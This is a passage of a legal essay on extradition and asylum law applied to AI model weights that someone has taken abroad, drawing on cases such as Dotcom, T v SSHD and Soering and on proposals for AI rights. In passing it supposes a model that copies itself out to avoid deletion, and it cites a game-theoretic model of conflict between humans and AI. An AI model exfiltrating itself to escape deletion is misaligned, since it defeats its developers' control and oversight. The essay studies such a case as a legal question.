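Under Article 1F(b), even a person who meets the Convention's definition of a refugee loses its protection if there are serious reasons for considering that they committed a "serious non-political crime" before being admitted to the country of refuge. This exclusion resembles the political offence exception in reverse, because the state may send back ordinary criminals.

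The leading British case is the House of Lords' *T v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1996). T belonged to the Front Islamique du Salut, which was on course to win Algeria's elections when the authorities stopped them. He was involved in planning a bombing at Algiers airport that killed ten people and a raid to seize weapons from a barracks, in which one person died. The British government accepted that he would face persecution if he returned, but the judges upheld his exclusion from refugee status.

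Lord Lloyd, speaking for three of the five judges, held that a crime is political only if it meets two conditions. The offender must have meant to overthrow or change a government, or to make it change its policy, and there must be a sufficiently close and direct link between the crime and that purpose. To assess the link, a court looks at the means used, including whether the target was governmental or civilian and whether the act was likely to kill or injure people indiscriminately. T met the first condition but not the second, because the airport bomb was almost bound to kill members of the public.

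The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in *INS v. Aguirre-Aguirre* (1999). Juan Aguirre-Aguirre had belonged to a Guatemalan student group that protested against bus fares and the government's failure to investigate disappearances. He estimated that he had helped to burn about ten buses. The group stoned, beat or tied up passengers who refused to get off. The immigration appeals board found that the criminal side of these acts outweighed the political side.

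A lower court had wanted the board to also consider the danger he faced in Guatemala. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, accepting the board's view that the risk of persecution does not make a completed crime less serious. It also held that a crime can be non-political without being atrocious. At an earlier stage of T's case, the English Court of Appeal had likewise refused to weigh the danger against the crime, according to UNHCR's *T v. Secretary of State for the Home Department*. The American decision relied on a rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2024 but left earlier decisions based on it standing.

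"Political" can therefore mean different things in asylum and extradition cases, even in the same court. In 1986 the Ninth Circuit declared in *Quinn* that a person's methods were irrelevant to extradition, but later that year it refused asylum-type protection to a former Irish Republican Army member because of his methods. One of the court's judges called this "a distinction without a difference", as Lord Lloyd noted in *T*.

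If the Convention did cover models, treating this one as an offender, rather than as a ward that could not commit crimes, would weaken its claim to protection. A model that copied itself out to avoid deletion was not trying to change any government's policy, so it would fail the first part of Lord Lloyd's test. Its best defence would be that the crime was not serious. UNHCR's handbook, which does not bind courts, reserves "serious" for capital crimes and very grave offences.

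The exclusion is a more realistic concern for the engineer in the first version, who is human and could apply for asylum. An engineer who wanted to force a change in the law on AI might satisfy Lord Lloyd's test, because the theft put nobody in danger, but one who only wanted to save a single model probably would not. Either would first have to show a risk of persecution, and the prospect of a fair trial for theft would not be enough.

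### A status in domestic law

The sheltering state could protect a model under its own law, even if the Convention does not cover it. A statute could forbid officials to send a protected model abroad, appoint a guardian for it and guarantee the computers needed to run it. According to UNHCR's text, governments at the 1951 conference expressed the hope that states would extend the Convention's treatment to people outside its terms. That recommendation was also about human beings, but nothing in it prevents a state from protecting models as well.

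Such a status would be weaker than a refugee's. A government that refuses to extradite a human refugee can cite its international duty under Article 33. A government protecting a model could cite only its own statute against any treaty duty to return the weights. Other countries would not have to recognise the status, and a later parliament could repeal it.

The drafters should also avoid copying Article 1F(b). Excluding serious criminals would bring back the question of whether a model can be guilty. The state could instead restrict or isolate harmful models because of the danger they pose, as the law does with dangerous dogs, without accusing them of anything.

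### Rights that have nothing to do with suffering

Some scholars would give AI systems legal rights whether or not the systems can suffer. To protect people, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that future systems as capable as humans should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much as companies can. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for similar property and contract rights.

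Salib and Goldstein start from a simple game. If humans and an AI with different goals leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking earns more points whatever the other side does, so both attack. The game uses illustrative numbers to show how each side's best choice can leave both worse off.

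A ban on deleting models, like the sheltering state's, does not reliably solve this. In the game-theoretic model, the AI will accept human control only if it gets more than the 1,000 points it could get by fighting. Humans will keep control and respect the ban only if they get more than the 3,000 points available from leaving the AI alone. Together, the two sides need more than 4,000 points. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 points instead of 5,000, no version of the ban works because there are too few points to satisfy both sides.

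If each exchange gives both sides 3 points, then 1,667 exchanges give each side 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and suggest that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange is worth d times the one before, even endless trade is worth at most 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. The argument therefore depends on very frequent trade or very patient traders.

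If the sheltering state alone adopted these rights, they would change little about extradition. Like a company, the model could own assets and appear in court but could not be surrendered as a person. The AI company might even benefit, because it could sue the model directly. The sheltering state also could not rely on Salib and Goldstein to defend what the model did. They oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce, because unlimited copying could make the systems too powerful, and they suggest that regulators might require the systems to share copies of their weights.

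The rights would matter more if the requesting state adopted them. A company could hardly claim to own, in the ordinary way, a system that could make its own contracts and sue for its own injuries, so the demand for the model as stolen property would be much weaker. The requesting state could then accuse the model of breaking the law without contradicting itself. But the penalties Salib and Goldstein have in mind are mainly losing money and being barred from certain transactions. If the model had assets in the requesting state, a court there could impose those penalties without asking for the model's return.

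## What would returning the weights involve, and could conditions be attached?

A state that returns a file can keep a copy, as France did with the HSBC data, so handing over the engineer's copy would not restore the company's exclusive control of the weights. Restoring it would require deleting every copy in the sheltering state, including any that officials made while considering the request.

### A file that fits on one drive

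Suppose the model has one trillion weights and the company stores each in two bytes. The file is then two terabytes, and a single large hard drive can hold ten copies. At one gigabyte per second, making another copy takes about 33 minutes. Storing each weight in half a byte shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes, with some loss of quality.

Sending the company one drive therefore achieves little, because it is so easy to make others.

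Deletion is hard to verify because an inspector can hardly ever confirm that no copies remain. Officials can shred a drive in front of witnesses, but someone may have copied it the week before. Comparing hashes would miss a copy that someone has altered, and an encrypted copy looks like random data. The company might recognise its model by its answers if somebody offered it to the public, but it could not use this method to detect a copy kept unused in storage.

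Checking that nobody runs the model is not much easier. Ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each can hold the full-size weights, and a government could easily hide them.

How much the company could trust a promise to delete the weights depends on who took them. An engineer who made one copy and kept it offline could hand over the drive and testify about it under oath. A government that sent an agent has a reason to keep a copy and the means to hide one. If the model copied itself out, the sheltering state may not know how many copies exist or where they are.

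A deletion order would still help the company. If the sheltering state made it a crime to keep the weights, no business there could openly sell access to the model, even if a few copies survived in secret.

### Kim Dotcom's drives

New Zealand's courts have dealt with recalling copied data in the case of Kim Dotcom, founder of the file-storage service Megaupload. The United States accuses him of criminal copyright infringement on a huge scale. On 20 January 2012, New Zealand police searched his home and an associate's at the request of the United States. They seized more than 135 electronic items holding about 150 terabytes, according to the Court of Appeal of New Zealand's *Her Majesty's Attorney-General v Kim Dotcom* (2014). That is enough for 75 copies of the model in the example.

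In February the Solicitor-General directed that the items stay in police custody until further notice. The police nevertheless let the FBI copy some of the drives and take a set of the copies to the United States in March. The government's lawyers later argued that the direction covered only the original devices, which had never left the country.

The Court of Appeal of New Zealand held that a seized "thing" under a 1992 mutual assistance statute includes the data on it, so removing clones of that data from the country without a new direction was unlawful. A later statute on searches excludes investigators' copies from its definition of a "thing seized", but it was not in force at the time. A sheltering state that wants its courts to control copies of a model should therefore mention copies in its legislation.

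The ruling did not bring the clones back. The court had required a direction beforehand partly because neither New Zealand's government nor its courts could make a foreign country return them. Justice Helen Winkelmann's orders of May 2013, reproduced in Scoop's *Judgment* (2013), reflect this limit. She could order the New Zealand police to identify which clones had left the country. If an original drive contained nothing relevant, the police had to return it and "request" that the Americans destroy their clone. On personal photographs and films, she wrote only that she expected the FBI not to keep them.

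New Zealand did have one effective means of control, because some of the data was encrypted. When Dotcom supplied passwords, the High Court had police officers promise not to pass them on, since the Americans could have used them to open the clones they already held. A court may therefore still be able to withhold the key to a file it can't recall. In the example case, too, the company has lost much less if the engineer left with an encrypted file and no key.

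The protection did not last. In *Kim Dotcom v Her Majesty's Attorney-General* (2014), a majority of the Supreme Court of New Zealand upheld the search warrants and left the removal of the clones to separate proceedings. The majority also said that people who object to a transfer need to reach a court before the data leaves, and that the Attorney-General should warn them in advance. An Ontario court had reviewed a transfer beforehand in 2013, when it declined to send copies of 32 Megaupload servers to the United States until the parties had tried to narrow down what would be sent.

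Dotcom received his warning but still failed to stop the transfer. In March 2022 a senior government lawyer decided to send the original devices and the clones, subject to conditions. Dotcom's lawyer argued that the police should first separate out private material, including videos of his children's births, according to RNZ's *Court gives go-ahead for Kim Dotcom's hard drives to be passed* (2024). The courts found this impractical and released the officers from their promises about the passwords. In November 2024 the Supreme Court of New Zealand ended the matter by refusing him a further appeal in *Dotcom v His Majesty's Attorney-General* (2024). His challenge to his own surrender was still before the courts then, and the Court of Appeal rejected it in July 2026.

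In the example case, this limit works against both states. The requesting state cannot use an order from its own courts to get the weights back from the sheltering state. If the sheltering state gives up its only copy in return for a promise and the promise is broken, its courts cannot get the copy back.

### What would deletion end?

The sheltering state's law forbids anyone to delete a model. The company could argue that deleting one of two identical files does not delete the model, just as burning one copy of a novel does not destroy the novel. Whether that is right depends on what the protected mind is.

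If the mind is the pattern of numbers in the file, it survives in the company's copy. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reaches a similar result from the theory that the content of a system's commitments and projects is what counts. On this theory, two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, so deleting one need not frustrate those interests while the other continues. The argument draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that psychological connection is what matters in survival, even if one person's life branches into two.

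The harm grows as the copies diverge, because each acquires contents that the other lacks. The paper allows for two exceptions, since a system might care whether its own particular copy continues, and a theory based on the capacity to feel might count every copy separately.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) takes a much stricter view. It imagines an AI called Emma and a developer who creates and deletes many versions of her during training. It treats each version as a distinct person, and deleting one as plausibly a serious wrong to her. Deletion might even be worse for Emma than death is for a human, since she could otherwise have lived indefinitely.

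The stricter view, that a copy is a separate person, is hard to accept for a file that nobody has run since the engineer copied it. Everything that has happened to that copy also happened to the original, and if it were a separate person, every routine backup would create a person and deleting an old backup would kill one. The view is much more plausible for a copy that has spent a year in the sheltering state, talking to people there and storing memories of that time.

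Even then, the sheltering state could save most of what makes the copy different. A model running for a year at 100 tokens of text per second would produce about 3.2 billion tokens. At roughly four bytes each, that is less than 13 gigabytes, or under one per cent of the size of the weights. The state could send this record to the company with a request to keep it. If the copy had been trained further, the state would have to save a second full set of weights, because training can change every number in the file.

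### Which unit does the law protect?

Many philosophers who write about this would not pick the file at all. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates:

- the model, meaning the calculation that the program and the weights define;
- the hardware running it;
- the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines do the work;
- the "thread", which continues through a conversation even if the company switches to a different model partway.

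David Chalmers rejects the first candidate because a model in this sense is abstract, does not change during a conversation, and varies too much between settings to have one set of beliefs. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may move between data centres and one chip may serve many conversations at once.

Beckmann and Butlin regard the virtual instance as the best of these. A model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and looks them up when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links to earlier text. Beckmann and Butlin cite these links against Jonathan Birch, who argues that little more than the written transcript connects one step to the next, and that this is not enough for a lasting mind. They also take seriously two views based on personas, the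 characters that a model adopts. On one of these views, a single mind can extend across many conversations in which the same model has the same persona.

If the virtual instance is the mind, a ban on deleting weight files protects the wrong thing, because a stored file contains no conversation in progress. People in both countries would also be ending a mind every time they closed a chat for good. The state could protect these minds better by keeping transcripts, since running the same weights on a transcript can rebuild nearly the same intermediate results.

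*This Is So Claude!* (2026) cites a longer list, with six ways of understanding an AI self: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and the system together with its tools and surroundings. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) names the number of distinct individuals as one possible thing to estimate, but favours measures that are easier to evaluate, because systems can be cloned, forked or moved between machines.

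A court can't leave the question open in this way. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows why with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. The paper concludes that the law should group AI systems by their goals. It also points out that California's frontier AI law requires companies to assess whether a model might evade their control, but doesn't settle what counts as the model when millions of instances are running.

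Their test is for liability, and they say it does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. A group of copies with one shared goal might count as a single offender and still contain many beings that can suffer. The sheltering state therefore cannot simply adopt the unit that liability law uses. Its parliament has to choose a unit for protection, and that choice largely decides whether its officials may delete the engineer's copy.

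| What the statute protects | Effect of deleting the engineer's copy | What the state would need first |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern of weights | None, while an identical file exists | A promise that the company will keep its file |
| Every stored copy | Destroys something protected | Nothing would make deletion lawful |
| A conversation or run | Ends any that is in progress | Transcripts, and weights that can resume them |
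| A persona of the model | None, while the company's model still has that persona | A promise not to train it away |
| A copy together with its history | Loses what happened after the taking | Safe transfer of that history |

These results are inferences, since no country has such a statute. The example law only prohibits deleting a model, so judges would have to decide which row applies. The company would argue for the first row. The engineer would answer that the company was about to erase the original, which would soon leave the copy abroad as the only one. A reliable promise to preserve the original would greatly weaken that argument.

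### Promises in extradition cases

States already surrender people on the strength of such promises, which lawyers call diplomatic assurances. The best established of these concern the death penalty. Under Article 11 of the European Convention on Extradition, a state that does not have the death penalty, or does not normally carry it out, may refuse to surrender someone who could be executed, unless the requesting state gives "such assurance as the requested Party considers sufficient" that the person will not be.

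*Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989) involved an inadequate promise. Jens Soering, a German, was 18 when his girlfriend's parents were murdered in Virginia in 1985. Police later arrested him in England, and the United States requested his extradition. Britain sought an assurance about the death penalty, but the Virginia prosecutor, who intended to seek a death sentence, promised only to tell the judge that Britain did not want one. The European Court of Human Rights held that surrendering Soering would expose him to inhuman treatment, mainly because he could expect to spend six to eight years on death row, but also because of his youth and mental state. Britain surrendered him in 1990, after the Americans agreed that he would not face a capital charge.

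The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *United States v. Burns* (2001), holding that the Canadian constitution required the justice minister to seek an assurance against execution in all but exceptional cases. Glen Sebastian Burns and Atif Rafay, two Canadians, were charged with murdering Rafay's family in Washington State when they were 18. Canada's extradition treaty allowed the minister to ask for the assurance, but he had chosen not to. The prosecutor in Washington gave it after the ruling, and a jury there later convicted both men.

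The sheltering state could copy *Burns* by passing a law that forbids officials to release or delete a protected model without an assurance. But the legal basis would be weaker, because both courts relied on rights that belong to human beings, and a model has only the rights that the sheltering state's own statute gives it. Article 11 also concerns the surrender of people, and the convention's article on property has no similar provision.

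The state's best legal basis for setting conditions is its freedom to refuse. Returning stolen articles under the Second Additional Protocol is optional, so a state that agrees can normally set the terms. Where Article 27 of the Budapest Convention applies, a state must consider granting a request in part or with conditions before it refuses.

Courts also accept that foreign justice may be harsher than their own. New Zealand's minister expected an American court to imprison Dotcom for at least 30 years, compared with 12 to 15 years for the same conduct in New Zealand. In *Dotcom v Minister of Justice & Anor* (2026), the Court of Appeal of New Zealand held that the test was whether New Zealanders would be shocked by his facing that sentence abroad, not whether they would be shocked if a New Zealand judge imposed it. By analogy, a judge in the sheltering state might have to tolerate some treatment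 of a model that would be illegal locally, though deletion would be the hardest to tolerate, as execution is in human cases.

### What the sheltering state might ask for

In *Othman v. United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights listed what makes an assurance reliable. Among other things, it should be specific, come from someone who can bind the authorities concerned, and allow outsiders to check whether they comply. A sheltering state might propose these three terms:

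- The company, and anyone who takes over its business, will keep a complete and unaltered copy of the weights.
- Nobody will retrain the model against its interests.
- Experts appointed by the sheltering state may inspect the company's handling of the model twice a year.

The company's promise to keep a copy of the weights is the easiest to check. Before deleting its own file, the sheltering state could choose 520 random numbers, enough for one a week for ten years. It would put each number in front of the complete file, calculate the hash, and keep only the numbers and hashes, which take up a few dozen kilobytes. Each week it would send the company one of the numbers and ask for the matching hash. The company could calculate that hash only from the whole file, so a correct answer would show that it still had every weight. The stored hashes would reveal nothing useful about the model.

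The requesting state could probably accept this promise. Storage for two terabytes costs very little, and Anthropic has already promised to preserve the weights of the models it releases publicly. But the company holds the file, and an official who merely passed on the sheltering state's wishes to the company would be repeating the Virginia prosecutor's offer to Britain. To make the promise binding on the company, the government would need a contract with it or a statute.

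It would also want an exception for court orders and dangerous models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to destroy algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. Governments are unlikely to give up that power over a model just because it was once stolen.

Storing the weights would not satisfy a sheltering state that thinks the mind exists only while the model runs. Keeping ten chips running at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $263,000 a year. A large company could afford that, but the two states would have to agree on what the model should do while it runs.

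A promise of **no harmful retraining** would require the states to agree on what the model's interests are, and an outsider could check compliance only by following the company's training work in detail. The requesting state could hardly accept it either, because companies use retraining to correct dangerous behaviour. The promise may also be unnecessary. If the pattern of weights is what matters, the first promise already protects it, because a company can retrain one copy and leave another untouched.

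The argument for inspectors is that stored weights, unlike a prisoner, can't tell a lawyer or a visiting diplomat when a government breaks its word. But inspection would open the company's most secret systems to a government that has just sheltered someone who stole from them. If that government sent the thief, the requesting state would certainly refuse. A neutral expert would be easier to accept, but isn't needed to check the promise to keep a copy, because the weekly hashes already do that.

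In return, the requesting state would want the sheltering state to promise that it had deleted every copy, and nobody could check that promise. The two sides could partly avoid the problem by leaving an encrypted copy with a neutral country and splitting the key between them, so that neither could open it alone. The model would then survive even if the company broke its promise, but the company would still have to trust that nobody had kept an unencrypted copy.

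### Returning a child

The Hague *Convention on the Civil Aspects of International Child Abduction* (1980) provides for the return of children without treating them as property or offenders. It applies to children under 16 who have been taken abroad, or kept there, in breach of custody rights under the law of the country where they habitually lived. Its preamble describes the interests of children as "of paramount importance" in custody matters.

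If the person left behind applies within a year, the court must order the child's return "forthwith", and it may have to explain any delay beyond six weeks. After a year it must still order the return unless the child has settled in the new country. The order sends the child back so that the courts of the home country can decide custody.

The exceptions for grave risk and for a mature child's objection are narrow. The risk must be of physical or psychological harm, or of an otherwise intolerable situation.

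Judges in international child abduction cases also often attach conditions to a return, such as requiring the parent left behind to provide separate housing. In *Golan v. Saada* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that a judge who finds a grave risk of harm to the child does not have to consider every measure that might reduce it before refusing the return. A sheltering state could take the same position on the weights if it doubted the company's promises.

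The convention would suit the requesting state in one respect, because its courts could ask for the model without calling it stolen goods or a fugitive. But the convention works because both countries regard the child as a person and have courts that will consider the child's welfare. In the example case, the requesting state treats the model as property, so no court there would consider what is best for it. Custody also carries duties towards the child, whereas the company holds the weights for its own benefit.

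The exceptions also fit badly. The grave-risk exception would apply if the company planned to delete the model, and those are the cases the states are likely to argue about. A court can interview a child alone about their objections, but it would struggle to tell whether a model's objection was its own or the result of the engineer's prompts or training. The original might also give a different answer from the copy.

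The rule on settled children fits rather better. A copy returned within weeks would have almost nothing that the original lacks, but after a year of separate use it might have much more. On the view in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, the case against deleting the copy would grow stronger as that difference increased. A requesting state that expects the sheltering state to take that view has a reason to request the weights quickly and to ask that nobody run the copy in the meantime.

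## What can the requesting state do after a refusal?

After a refusal, the company whose weights were stolen can still sue in the sheltering state. The requesting state can ask prosecutors there to bring a case against the suspect, accuse the other government of breaking a treaty, or impose sanctions. Each step is more hostile than the last, but the later ones are no more likely to recover the weights, and the company's suit may well achieve the most.

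### Why the company should sue, and not its government

The political offence exception does not apply to private claims, but a different rule would obstruct the requesting state if it sued in the company's place. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's criminal penalties or taxes, because a government has no authority to enforce its commands abroad. English judges have long disagreed about whether the rule also covers other "public laws", through which a state uses powers that only a state has.

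The problem arose in *Attorney General of New Zealand v Ortiz* (1983). In about 1972 a man found the carved front of a Maori food store in a swamp in Taranaki. A dealer exported it without the necessary permission and sold it to the collector George Ortiz, who later sent it to Sotheby's in London for auction. New Zealand sued for the carving under a statute providing that illegally exported historic articles "shall be forfeited" to the Crown. It lost because the House of Lords held that the Crown would become the owner only when officials seized the carving, which they had never done.

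The judges in the court below added that they would not have enforced the statute even if it had made the Crown the owner. Lord Denning considered it a public law, and his two colleagues a penal one. The Lords left open whether such a statute could be enforced. A requesting state that claimed the weights as forfeited because someone had exported them without a licence would face the same objections.

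Britain lost a similar case in Australia in 1988. It had sued to stop Australian publishers from releasing *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the retired British intelligence officer Peter Wright. The suit was for breach of confidence, an ordinary private claim that an AI company would also bring over its weights. The High Court of Australia dismissed it because Britain's real interest was governmental, namely national security. In *Attorney-General for the United Kingdom v Wellington Newspapers Ltd*, which concerned the same book, a New Zealand court was more sympathetic to Britain and called it "anachronistic" for judges to deny themselves the power to protect a friendly state's security. A government laboratory suing over stolen weights would need a court that took the New Zealand view.

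Iran won its appeal in *Government of the Islamic Republic of Iran v The Barakat Galleries Limited* (2007), in the English Court of Appeal. It sought to recover eighteen carved jars, bowls and cups, up to 5,000 years old, from a London gallery. The judges assumed for the purposes of the appeal that looters had recently dug them up in Iran. They held that Iranian law had made the state the owner of antiquities still in the ground, without taking anything from an existing owner. Iran was therefore suing as an owner rather than exercising sovereign power, so it could claim the objects even though it had never possessed them.

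The Court of Appeal distinguished this from confiscation. A state that takes private property by decree must take possession of it before it can claim it from the former owner in England. A requesting state that nationalised the company's models after the theft would therefore have a weak claim to the copy abroad, which it had never possessed. Its claim would be stronger if its law had made it the owner of such models from their creation, as Iran's did with antiquities. The judges also thought it good policy to help countries recover their heritage and cited several international agreements on the subject, but no similar agreement covers model weights.

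A private company avoids most of this because its interest in the weights is commercial. But judges look at the substance of a claim, so the company should limit its government's involvement in the suit. In the 1930s a Spanish bank sued in London for securities belonging to the deposed king, Alfonso XIII. It lost because it was really asserting the rights of the Spanish Republic, which had outlawed him and seized his property. If the requesting state paid for the company's suit and asked for the weights to go to a ministry, the company could lose for the same reason.

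A court may allow a lawsuit even when a foreign government agency is involved. In 2004 an Australian court let a receiver appointed by the US Federal Trade Commission sue for the proceeds of a credit card fraud, because the aim was to compensate the victims.

### How the law on AI minds could defeat the suit

The sheltering state's ban on deleting models would prevent a judge there from ordering deletion. If its law also bars anyone from owning a model, a claim for the copy's return as property fails.

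A claim for breach of confidence could survive, because it depends on the engineer's promise to keep the employer's secrets rather than on who owns the model. Without having the model deleted or traded, a judge could order the engineer to keep the file offline and show it to nobody. If the engineer obeyed, the company would regain much of the secrecy it had lost, even though the engineer still had the file.

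The sheltering state's parliament would have to legislate further to defeat this claim too, for example by making rescue a defence to breach of confidence or by giving models a right to run and talk to people. If models had that right, an order to keep the file offline would resemble imprisonment, and judges would be unlikely to make one. They might still award damages, although few engineers could pay what a frontier model is worth.

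If a ministry of a foreign government holds the weights, the company they were stolen from would have to sue that government in its own courts, which may not allow the suit. If the company sued at home, it would face the defence of foreign state immunity. It could still sue private businesses that knowingly used the stolen model and had assets in the requesting state. Such judgments would not recover the weights but would deter most international companies from using them.

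### Asking the sheltering state to prosecute

Some treaties, such as the Hague Convention on hijacking, require a state that refuses extradition for any reason to submit the case to its own prosecutors. Lawyers call this duty "extradite or prosecute". General extradition treaties are narrower. Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Extradition and Article 4 of the United Nations Model Treaty, a state that refuses because the suspect is its own national must submit the case if the requesting state asks. Neither text imposes this duty when a state refuses because the offence is political.

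The requesting state could therefore insist on a referral to prosecutors if the taker was an agent and a national of the sheltering state, but not if the taker was a foreign engineer sheltered as a political offender. After a referral, the prosecutors would only have to consider the case as seriously as a comparable domestic one. They might drop it for lack of evidence, and they would be investigating an operation that their own government had ordered.

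If local law treats taking the weights as lawful, prosecutors there cannot charge an engineer for it, but they could still charge the engineer for also taking customer data.

A local trial can also block later extradition. Article 9 of the European Convention forbids extradition for an offence on which the requested state's courts have already given final judgment. A quick acquittal or a token fine could therefore protect the engineer permanently, even if a later government wanted to surrender them.

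The main benefit for the weights would be that the court could hold the copy as an exhibit while the case continued, which would temporarily stop the engineer from running that copy. After a conviction, courts in many countries can return stolen property to the victim, but the judge would again have to accept that the weights were property.

### Suing the other government

The requesting state can claim that the refusal breached a treaty, if a court has power to hear the claim. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has that power only if both states have consented. Even if the requesting state wins, it may not get the weights back. In *Djibouti v. France*, the ICJ treated its finding against France as a sufficient remedy and did not order France to send the file Djibouti had requested.

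A claim about the theft itself is more promising if the sheltering state sent the person who took the weights, because a state is responsible for what its agents do. International law has no general ban on spying, but secretly copying files on another state's territory arguably violates that state's sovereignty. The usual remedy is to restore the situation that existed before the wrong, unless that is impossible or wholly disproportionate. For model weights, restoration would mean removing every copy from the sheltering state's control, which nobody could verify.

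The ICJ has made a more modest order that would suit the weights. In December 2013 Australian intelligence officers seized documents and electronic data from the Canberra office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste in an arbitration against Australia. Three months later the court ordered Australia to keep the material, and any copies, under seal while the case continued. Australia returned the material in 2015, and Timor-Leste dropped its claim. Sealing a file doesn't delete or trade it, so the sheltering state could obey such an order without breaking its own law.

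If the sheltering state gave the company no remedy for the loss of its secret, the requesting state could also complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). If the complaint succeeded, the WTO could eventually allow the requesting state to withdraw trade benefits from the sheltering state. But the WTO's appeal court lost its quorum in December 2019, and since then losing states have often been able to stall a ruling by appealing.

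### Countermeasures

A state that has suffered a wrong can also respond without going to court. It may take countermeasures, acts that would normally breach its own duties to the other state but are lawful because that state broke the law first. It might, for example, stop extraditing people to the sheltering state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under these articles,

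- the other state must actually have committed a wrongful act;
- the aim must be to make it comply, not to punish it;
- the response must be proportionate to the injury;
- the injured state must first demand compliance and, except for urgent steps, offer to negotiate;
- the response may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights;
- the response must end when the other state complies.

The first condition is the main obstacle. If the treaty allowed the sheltering state to refuse, the refusal was not a wrongful act, and a requesting state that retaliates by breaking its own obligations would itself be in breach.

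A cyber operation to delete the copies would be the most direct countermeasure, and probably the hardest to justify. Under the articles, countermeasures should be reversible where possible. The requesting state could argue that deletion is reversible because the company has an identical original, but that argument would fail once the copy had diverged from the original. The operation would also miss copies on drives not connected to a network. No court has ruled on a case like this.

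A government can respond in unfriendly but lawful ways without proving that the other state did anything wrong. Switzerland breached no treaty when it suspended ratification of a tax agreement with France over the HSBC files. The requesting state could similarly cut aid, refuse visas or cancel research projects.

### American sanctions for stolen secrets

The United States has a sanctions law specifically for trade secrets, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which took effect on 5 January 2023. It requires the president to sanction foreign persons who knowingly engage in or benefit from a significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens interests such as national security or the country's economic health. Morgan Lewis' *An Initial Look at PAIPA's Scope and Legal Risks* (2023) noted in August that the deadlines for action had passed with no reported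 use of the law.

The first sanctions came in February 2026 (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). According to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Peter Williams, an Australian, had stolen eight secret hacking techniques from his employer, an American defence contractor. He sold them to a Russian broker, Operation Zero, for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. The United States sanctioned the broker, its owner and a related company in the United Arab Emirates.

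The second use, on 19 October 2026, concerned AI. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the sanctions targeted Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Linwei Ding founded; MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in it; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The Justice Department is appealing against Ding's acquittal of economic espionage, but the sanctions did not require proof of a link to the Chinese government. The Act covers only thefts that occurred on or after 5 January 2023. Ding's uploads began in spring 2022, so only the later ones count.

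The Office of Foreign Assets Control's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists severe measures against MiraclePlus's funds. They include a freeze on property and a ban on all transactions except importing goods. They also prohibit bank transfers and foreign exchange under American jurisdiction, large loans from American banks, and significant investment by Americans.

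These measures make a stolen file harder to exploit, because a sanctioned company would struggle to raise money, buy chips or collect payments from customers abroad. They do not require anyone to return or delete the file. They would hardly affect an engineer who kept one copy offline and sold nothing, and an American engineer would not be a foreign person under the Act. Sanctions are therefore most useful against a government or business that wants the model for profit.

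American policymakers are also considering sanctions for distillation, where a rival copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to authorise such sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, mentions the institute's earlier recommendation to consider using the existing Act.

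A large sheltering state could retaliate. China promised unspecified "necessary measures" after the October sanctions. A week later, its commerce ministry published draft rules that would allow restrictions on trade, investment and entry for foreign entities that infringe Chinese trade secrets in ways that threaten national interests (Yin, 2026, *China seeks input on new rules to protect trade secrets*).

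### Is the protection sincere?

A sheltering state that uses its law on AI minds as a pretext for refusal is not performing its treaties in good faith. Its refusal would then be a wrongful act, and the requesting state could take countermeasures. No treaty has a test for telling a pretext from a sincere reason, but international courts have compared what states said they were doing with what they did.

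In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Japan defended its whaling as scientific research, which the whaling convention allowed. The ICJ asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for its stated scientific aims, and found by twelve votes to four that they were not. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced little published science. The court did not try to discover the officials' private motives.

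A WTO case from the same year concerned the European Union's ban on seal products. The judges accepted that cruelty to seals was a genuine moral concern for Europeans. They still ruled against the EU, partly because it could not reconcile its exception for Inuit hunts with that concern.

A court or arbitrator could examine the sheltering state's conduct in the same way. The state's case would be stronger if its law predated the taking, especially if officials had already enforced it. But timing alone is weak evidence, because a government planning a theft could pass the law first, and a parliament acting in good faith might not think about the problem until a case arose.

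How the state treats its own models is better evidence, because protecting them is a burden. If the law has forced local companies to keep old models they wanted to delete, it is unlikely to be a sham. If the law protects only models that arrive from abroad, the state would have to explain why its own do not matter.

How the refusing state uses the model is probably the most revealing evidence of whether it believes the model can suffer. A state that believes this might run the model for the model's own sake, or let it do work it had agreed to. Selling the model's services or putting it to military use would be very hard to reconcile with that belief.

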